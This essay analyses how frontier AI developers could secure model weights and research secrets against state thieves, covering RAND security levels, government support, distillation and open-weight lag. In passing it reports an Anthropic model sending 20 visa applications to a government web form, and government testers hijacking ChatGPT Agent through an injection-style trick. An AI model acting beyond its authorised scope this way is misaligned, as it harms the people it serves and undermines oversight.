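Restricted clusters and insider-threat programmes take longer because they change how people work. Anthropic says it created restricted clusters within eight months of starting its security effort in April 2026, so a determined company can move faster than the table suggests. An insider-threat programme also needs time to establish a baseline of normal behaviour, and it will produce many false alarms until then.

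Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. They think SL5 would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies. Progress so far has been slower. Two and a half years after RAND published its seven measures, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly still at or slightly below SL3. The companies may have adopted most of the seven and missed SL3 for other reasons, or their systems may have grown faster than their defences. Either explanation is a reason to doubt that a company could reach SL4 in two to three years without making it a much higher priority.

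### Being ready to switch on SL5

The SL5 Task Force expects developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to adopt SL5 rules at short notice, but not to work under them from now on. Its draft standard allows six months for the switch, while *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that hosts the project, gives three to six months.

Under the plan, a developer would build the secure site, buy the right chips and train staff in advance, but could continue most of its research as before. If a model became dangerous or valuable enough, the developer would move it and the people who need it to the secure network. This avoids years of slow work on models that may not need such protection, though the developer has to pay for the preparation even if it never uses it.

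Six months is enough time to move a model, but not to design a chip or build a shielded data centre. The table gives illustrative lead times for a developer that wants to be ready by the end of 2028.

| Item | Assumed lead time | Latest start for the end of 2028 | Ready if work starts in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips with new protections | 4 years | End of 2024 | End of 2030 |
| Shielded data centre | 3 years | End of 2025 | End of 2029 |
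| Vetted and trained staff | 18 months | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |

Extra money can pay for more builders, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers cannot influence a chip after its maker has planned the architecture. If a maker settles a new design every two years, a customer that arrives one month late has to wait almost two years for the next chance.

The Task Force's own target may be too optimistic. Gekker and colleagues were writing in early 2026, and five years from then would be 2031. The Institute for Security and Technology also thinks that, on the current path, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. The Task Force thinks that is when they would most need SL5, and OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

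As a partial solution, Nevo proposes that the US Defense or Energy Department first build small secure sites that can run models but not carry out their main training. Engineers could use these sites to test the design, and the sites could also hold a model in an emergency if it was found after training to need SL5 protection. RAND's later design for a secure inference centre would suit this purpose. Of the slow investments, a small site like this looks like the best to start with because it needs far fewer chips and less power than a training centre, though it would not protect a model during training.

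Full-scale sites would cost much more. Nevo estimates "tens of billions" of dollars, without a breakdown, and the other four lists include no price for SL5. IAPS reports that US operators plan to invest hundreds of billions a year, mostly in AI data centres. If secure sites cost $30 billion over five years and the industry invested $300 billion a year, the sites would account for 2% of its investment. This excludes losses from slower research, which could be larger.

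Some of the proposals are much cheaper. IAPS suggests that DARPA, the US military's research agency, speed up research on secure hardware by hiring two more programme managers, one for AI hardware and one for physical supply chains. They would need research budgets too, but results from a shared programme could help every developer.

### What a company cannot buy

A security company can tell a developer which attacks it has seen on its customers' networks. An intelligence agency may know what a foreign service plans to do next, because it has broken into that service's systems or recruited one of its officers. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta reports that Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who agreed with the SL3 rating, said developers would need classified threat assessments and specialised expertise from the government.

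A warning helps only if someone at the company is allowed to receive it and can act on it, so Nevo wants faster security clearances for key staff. Agencies may still withhold their best information, because an intruder who sees a company suddenly replace one type of router could infer that it had been warned. Agencies could sometimes give the advice without the reason, for example by telling several developers to replace that router in the same week.

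**Clearance checks** go deeper than private vetting. According to Gekker and colleagues, US investigators look at an applicant's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and a false answer can have legal consequences beyond losing the job. This is a lot to ask of someone who wants to work on language models. Gekker's team suggests that the government could run only some of the checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance. That would fill the largest gap in private vetting and be less intrusive than a full clearance check.

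Counter-intelligence also depends on legal powers. A company can question an employee or remove their access, but it can't wiretap or arrest the foreign officer who is recruiting them. Nevo wants US intelligence agencies to set up a dedicated programme to collect and share information on threats to AI systems. He also suggests that employees who could single-handedly undermine important security systems may eventually need special protection.

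Governments can also offer more realistic tests. Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and the US military's Cyber Command to attack strategically important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, physical break-ins, deception and employees' login details. Developers would then have to fix the serious problems quickly. Commercial testers can imitate only part of this. For example, a company can give them access to a machine inside its network, as if a zero-day had already worked, and see how far they get. This tests how well the company contains an intruder, but not whether it would notice the methods a state would use to get in.

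A smaller collaboration suggests that government testers can find vulnerabilities a developer has missed. In July 2025, experts from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, examined ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found two new vulnerabilities, which at first seemed impossible to exploit. They then combined these with a trick that hijacked the AI agent itself, and the attack worked about half the time. The test covered a product rather than OpenAI's training systems, so it is only indirect evidence for the tests Nevo wants.

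Only a state can credibly threaten another state. Gekker and colleagues propose that the US write a detailed, mostly secret policy on how to respond to the theft or sabotage of AI, and publish a shorter, vaguer version. Responses could include sanctions and diplomatic measures. No US office is responsible for writing such a policy.

Deterrence has several weaknesses. The US government can usually work out who carried out a major cyberattack, but it's harder to prove this publicly without exposing its sources. Threatening to punish the theft of model weights could also draw more attention to them. And the United States would be asking other countries not to do something close to what the NSA did when it took Huawei's source code. A threat may still deter some attackers, but a developer shouldn't accept weaker defences because of it.

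### What governments have done by December 2026

The US government accepted much of the diagnosis early. According to Gekker and colleagues, a national security memorandum in October 2024 made it official policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence services. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 then called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST took a first step towards those standards a year later with the draft by Guo and Tomlinson. The NSA has had an AI Security Center since 2023, and it publishes general advice on securing AI systems.

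A section of the 2026 US defence bill proposed security rules for companies that sell AI to the Defense Department, including rules on insiders and supply chains. Congress passed a version of it in December 2025. Another bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act of 2025, would have the NSA write a guide to protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign states.

The White House became more active after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a secret test of their hacking ability. The order rules out mandatory licensing, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, whom the government can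 help choose, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days.

The order deals mainly with what a model could do to other people's computers. It could still help developers indirectly, because officials who test a powerful model have a reason to care whether somebody steals it. But giving them early access may also add another place where the model needs protection.

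In October a White House body called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that reporting incidents was "not optional". Anthropic had just disclosed that one of its models had sent 20 visa applications to the State Department through a public web form. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement named no penalties. The statement covers incidents involving companies' models, so it is somewhat unclear whether a break-in that failed to reach the weights would count. IAPS recommended a broader system that would include near misses and have the government send declassified warnings back to companies.

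The European Union has the most direct legal requirement. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies a year later. An accompanying voluntary code asks developers to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Neither the law nor the code sets a RAND security level, so the strength of the requirement depends largely on what the Commission accepts as adequate.

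Britain relies mostly on cooperation. Its AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements, and the government published a voluntary code on the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025. That November it introduced a bill to bring large data centres under its cybersecurity rules.

China has stricter reporting rules, which since November 2025 have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. A Chinese government framework from 2024 also lists theft of model parameters and planting of backdoors among the risks of AI. As in the other countries, no published rule in China is known to require defences that could stop a top foreign intelligence service.

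| Measure | Binding on developers? | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | No | Early government access to models with strong hacking abilities |
| NIST draft, July 2026 | No | Basic protection of the computing environment |
| US demand for incident reports, October 2026 | Officials say it is, but have named no penalties | Immediate disclosure of incidents involving models |
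| EU AI Act | Yes | "Adequate" security for the most capable models and their infrastructure |
| UK code of practice, January 2025 | No | Good security practice from design to retirement |
| Chinese reporting rules, November 2025 | Yes | Reports of serious incidents within hours |

Governments have done the most on reporting and on testing what models can do, and much less, at least publicly, on clearances, counter-intelligence and attack tests on developers' own systems. They may be giving some of this help in secret, but if so, it had not raised OpenAI or Anthropic above SL3 by the time of the reported assessments.

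### When help brings control

A government that protects a developer also gains power over it. An agency that vets researchers can end someone's career by withdrawing a clearance. Testers who search for weaknesses learn how to break in. Under Nevo's plan, the government would own the full-scale SL5 sites, so officials could decide who enters the buildings where companies run their best models.

Events in 2026 show why companies might worry. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. After the June executive order, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a US think tank that favours limited government, warned that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking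 30-day government access to frontier models*.

Less than two weeks after the order, the administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off worldwide. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* argues that such restrictions also take useful tools away from network defenders. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give models to British government testers until the White House had taken steps to secure American systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

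Refusing help with security would not have prevented any of this. The US government used powers it already had over contracts and exports, or simply asked. A developer that turns down clearances and warnings remains subject to its own state and becomes easier for foreign states to steal from. Chinese developers have even less room to refuse, because the law requires them to support state intelligence work.

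Companies and lawmakers can still limit how much control governments gain by helping. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei supports legal requirements for companies to protect their weights, test their defences and work with the government against major attackers. He would also let the government block dangerous models, but only for four specified risks and with safeguards against political favouritism. Gekker and colleagues suggest independent audits, possibly under a joint board of government and industry so that neither side dominates. A law could also bar agencies from keeping copies of weights, require them to report every flaw they find to the developer, and let researchers appeal if they lose a clearance.

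Such limits are hard to enforce when the rules are secret. In August the White House did not plan to publish its framework for assessing models, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. The framework was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. The government has good reason to hide details that would help an attacker, such as the contents of its hacking tests, but it could still publish who makes the decisions, on what grounds, and how a company can challenge them.

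## Is protection on this scale achievable, and is it worth the cost?

Government help would make SL5 easier to reach, but the views of the experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report ranged from SL3 being enough to OC5 operations being unstoppable. RAND believed that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. However, it left measures that need novel research out of its SL5 benchmark, so it saw the problem mainly as one of engineering and willingness to act.

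The experts agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which ones contributed most to security. A developer that can afford only half of the measures in a benchmark therefore gets little guidance on which to choose.

An online exchange about RAND's security levels gives the pessimists' reasoning in more detail. One participant proposed calling security state-proof if a Chinese attempt to steal a model's weights would have an 80% to 90% chance of failing over two years, even if the theft were one of China's three most important hacking operations of the year. A former security professional replied that no measures could protect a file in use that well, and that the only alternative was not to create the file. The same person added that RAND had left out several standard spying techniques, and that no company would accept the isolation and supplier rules. In this person's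 experience, organisations that hear what strong security requires often refuse, install something much weaker and call it equivalent.

Neither participant offered data, and nobody has yet built an SL5 system and let a state-level team attack it. The claim about companies' willingness has more support, because OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly still at or slightly below SL3 in December 2026.

Protection is much more achievable if the weights lose most of their value within a few months, because the developer then doesn't need to meet the two-year target. To have an 80% chance of keeping the weights safe for two years, a developer must hold the risk of theft below 1% a month. If it can only get the risk down to 5% a month, the chance of theft is about 71% over two years, but about 19% over four months.

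### Preventing, delaying and detecting a theft

A developer can try to prevent a theft, delay it or detect it. Prevention is the hardest, because the defence has to block every route to the weights for as long as they matter. The experts who thought OC5 operations were unstoppable may well be right about prevention but too pessimistic about delay. A slow outgoing link delays a thief who is already inside the network, so the model is older by the time it is stolen.

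RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups go undetected for years. To improve detection, its SL3 benchmarks include decoy systems and frequent searches for intruders. The SL4 benchmarks add hardware protection for the monitoring logs and regular tests in which staff try to steal the weights.

Slowing a theft makes detection more likely. If defenders have a 10% chance each month of finding an intruder, they will catch about 4% of thefts that take 12 days and 72% of those that take a year.

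A developer that discovers a theft can't get the weights back, but it can shut the intruder out before the next model is ready. It can also warn the government and hurry to fix the software flaws that the stolen model could find. RAND calls planning for a stolen model important but leaves it outside the scope of its report. Such planning is more urgent if the sceptics are right, because a developer that can't rule out theft needs to know how it would respond.

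### Ideas that fit in a conversation

Protecting weights helps less if rivals can gain the same abilities by other means, such as stealing the methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an algorithmic secret is and how easy it is to defend. Experts at their workshop said that an idea like the transformer, which changed the whole field, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A 300-word description of such an idea takes up about two kilobytes, nearly a billion times less than Kimi K3's published weights, so a cap on outgoing data can't stop it.

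Brass-Gershovich and colleagues match five levels of protection to RAND's five classes of attacker. They list 44 attack methods, six of which are not on RAND's list for weights. Most of the six involve watching and listening, such as surveillance from inside or outside the building. Others involve former employees and poisoned training data that makes a model reveal secrets.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds | Effect on daily work |
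|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Private copies of AI tools for internal tests, intrusion detection | Minimal |
| 2 | Individual professionals | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, encrypted devices | Minimal |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments, labelled documents, no personal devices | Noticeable |
| 4 | Most routine state operations | Air-gapped networks, soundproof rooms, review of publications | Likely to change how the company operates |
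| 5 | Most top-priority state operations | Isolated buildings, cleared staff, separate suppliers for each compartment | Severe, with no exceptions even when systems fail |

A developer may choose different levels for its weights and its secrets, for example level 4 for weights and level 2 for secrets. That would avoid a lot of disruption, but a state could still learn how to build the next model.

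The state's gain from stealing methods depends on its other resources. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed about every eight months, a thief who took every method a developer had invented in the past four months could match the developer's results with about 30% less computing power than it would need without them. A thief with a tenth of the developer's computing power would need about two years' worth of methods to make up the difference. These are averages, and a single breakthrough could save far more computing power.

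That tenfold gap is realistic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet the leading Chinese models are only months behind, so their makers must have other ways of keeping up.

### Copying a model through its answers

One of those ways is distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's answers. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. They can also distil a competitor's model without permission by sending it millions of questions and training on the replies, which a weight enclave does not prevent.

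In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale. It gave the total number of exchanges (one request and Claude's answer) for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
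| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the companies mostly used networks of fake accounts. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is fewer than 900 a day per account, which a busy programmer's AI agent might also produce. RAND's SL3 benchmark limits how many answers each login can get, but this does little to stop someone with thousands of logins.

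Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. These requests exposed data from Chinese police and login details for a Russian government database to an American company. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions, but it competes with all seven companies, and outsiders can't examine the account records behind its claims.

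The companies particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, the working it writes before an answer, because a model trained on it learns more than one trained on answers alone. Anthropic now shows only a summary of the reasoning, although some companies found ways to recover the full text. Other safeguards worked better, and Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best public model. It turned instead to an older Claude model and one from another American company.

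Distillation can also spread dangerous abilities. In Anthropic's research, a distilled model could gain skills in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects, and it did not inherit the teacher's safeguards.

But a rival can distil only a model it can query. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not open to the public. This is another reason weight security matters most before a release.

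Distillation explains only part of the Chinese companies' progress. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged that distillation clearly contributed to the model's success but came nowhere near explaining all of it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, also thought it could not explain Kimi K3's performance by itself, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. Another factor, according to the newsletter Interconnects, is the market for training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Leading American developers pay very high prices for new environments, and companies that follow them can buy the same ones later at a steep discount. Better security at OpenAI or Anthropic would not affect those sales.

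### How far behind are open-weight models?

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones shows how long a closed model's abilities stay exclusive. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open models took to reach earlier closed models' benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such estimates. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* looked only at hacking. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

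| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
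| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Open models do worse on private tests, perhaps because developers can tune a model to a public one. thezvi also thought that Kimi K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. The 93-day figure therefore probably understates how far open models lag, and half a year may be a better estimate for hacking.

The lag between closed and open models has generally shortened. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, open models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 16 months after its release, and GPT-4o that December, after about seven months. AISI put the lag in hacking ability at six to ten months for most of 2025.

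These figures don't directly measure how far one state is behind another, because the strongest models in both countries may be unreleased. Epoch AI has also compared Chinese and American models, including both open and closed ones. Since 2023, the Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

### What is a stolen model worth?

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes two ways of measuring the gap between a leader and a follower. The usual, backward-looking measure is how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. A thief cares about the forward-looking gap, which is how long the thief would need to reach the leader's present ability without stealing anything. This gap has to be forecast, because it depends on how fast the thief's own research will go.

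If both sides keep moving at the same pace, the two gaps are equal. Suppose the thief is L months behind, for example four, and the stolen model's advantage over the thief's own models shrinks steadily to zero over that time. If copying the weights takes d months, the share of the total advantage that remains is ((L − d)/L)².

| Time needed to copy the weights | Value left with a 4-month gap | Value left with a 7-month gap |
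|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 100% | 100% |
| 1 month | 56% | 73% |
| 2 months | 25% | 51% |
| 3 months | 6% | 33% |

A cap on outgoing data can therefore remove most of a stolen model's value without stopping the theft. The same calculation weakens the case for very expensive defences, because even an instant theft gains the thief only a few months.

There are two important exceptions. An intruder who stays inside can copy each new model as it appears, and so never falls far behind. The damage from a stolen model can also outlast its short useful life. An intelligence service that spent four months using it to find zero-days could install implants that lasted for years.

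The calculation changes again if AI automates AI research, because the stolen model can then help build its successors. Suppose automation makes research four times as fast. A four-month lag then equals 16 months of progress at the old speed. If a rival that far behind steals the automated researcher and has enough chips to run many copies, it can start on that progress immediately. With fewer chips it might only double its speed, and the theft would gain it eight months' worth. This is why thezvi wrote of Kimi K3 that it was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models but that "the months are denser now".

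Rivals might also find it harder to catch up without theft. If a developer kept its automated researcher for internal use, competitors couldn't distil its answers or study it as a product. Theft would then be one of the few ways to get its abilities, and the forward-looking gap could grow well beyond four months.

### The price in speed and openness

Nobody has measured how much SL5 would slow research, but the proposed restrictions give some idea. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. A developer could host its own model inside the protected network, but small teams without one would lose a tool that many programmers now use all day. Researchers would also need approval to publish and could work remotely only from approved places. Only one of the 20 experts consulted for that report specialised in AI research, so it may underestimate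 the disruption.

Stricter security is worth the delay if it saves more of a developer's lead, on average, than it uses up. If it slows research by 10%, the developer loses about 1.2 months a year to an equally fast rival. If a theft would wipe out a four-month lead, the security must therefore cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 30 percentage points. With a 12-month lead, the threshold is 10 points. Faster research for everyone would not change these thresholds, because each month of lead would matter more whether it was lost to delay or to theft.

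This calculation treats a theft as a permanent loss of the lead, which is too pessimistic when a rival steals only the weights and can't repeat the work behind them, since it will fall behind again. The calculation also ignores harm to the public, such as the use of a stolen model in a biological attack, which could justify strict security regardless of its effect on the lead. Inexpensive measures that barely slow development are easily justified. The case for SL5 is weakest for a model that rivals will soon match, and strongest for one that can automate research or help make weapons.

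Protection on this scale would also make collaboration harder. Researchers who can't travel freely or discuss their work with other teams will have fewer ideas to combine, and universities may find it hard to work with a company that requires background checks. Google published the transformer, which let the whole field build on it, but a company at level 4 might have kept it secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it is highly contested whether society gains more from sharing such ideas or controlling them, and they take no position.

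Protection on this scale would probably also reduce outside scrutiny. Independent researchers can test a public model remotely, but they would have to enter the protected network to examine an unreleased one. A developer could admit a few vetted outside evaluators, let them work there under supervision, and agree in advance that they may publish their conclusions as long as they reveal no secrets. Somebody else would have to run the vetting, because the developer should not be able to exclude evaluators merely for being critical.

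Strict security also favours large companies, because a shielded building costs much the same whoever owns it. A fixed cost equal to 5% of Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing power would have been more than half of what MiniMax and Zhipu spent combined. Shared secure sites would help, but they would also put several companies' models in one place for a thief to target.

The objection that worries developers most is that a less careful rival may overtake them. After Kimi K3's success, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States could not afford to slow AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. He was not discussing security, but the same reasoning applies to anything that slows a leading company. The rival's own safeguards also matter. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the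 model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### What the lead can buy

Supporters of strong security reply that theft could give the careless rival the same advantage all at once. A developer can reconsider each year whether protection is worth losing a tenth of its speed, but it cannot reverse the theft of its weights.

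They also value the lead because it gives defenders time. In December 2026, thezvi wrote in *AI #197* that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic found cryptographic weaknesses, and organisations can change their encryption while the methods remain secret. Theft of the methods, or of the models that found them, could end that period early.

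Even a lead of a few months can help defenders. Selected defenders had access to Mythos Preview from April 2026. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Defenders had roughly half a year to prepare for a model that anyone could use in this way, but would have had almost no time if someone had stolen Mythos Preview in April and published it.

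A lead also lets a developer slow down for safety work without falling behind. A 93-day lead would cover two pauses as long as Anthropic's six-week training delay. But better security does not ensure that the developer uses the time for safety, and a company could instead use the lead to build a more dangerous model sooner.
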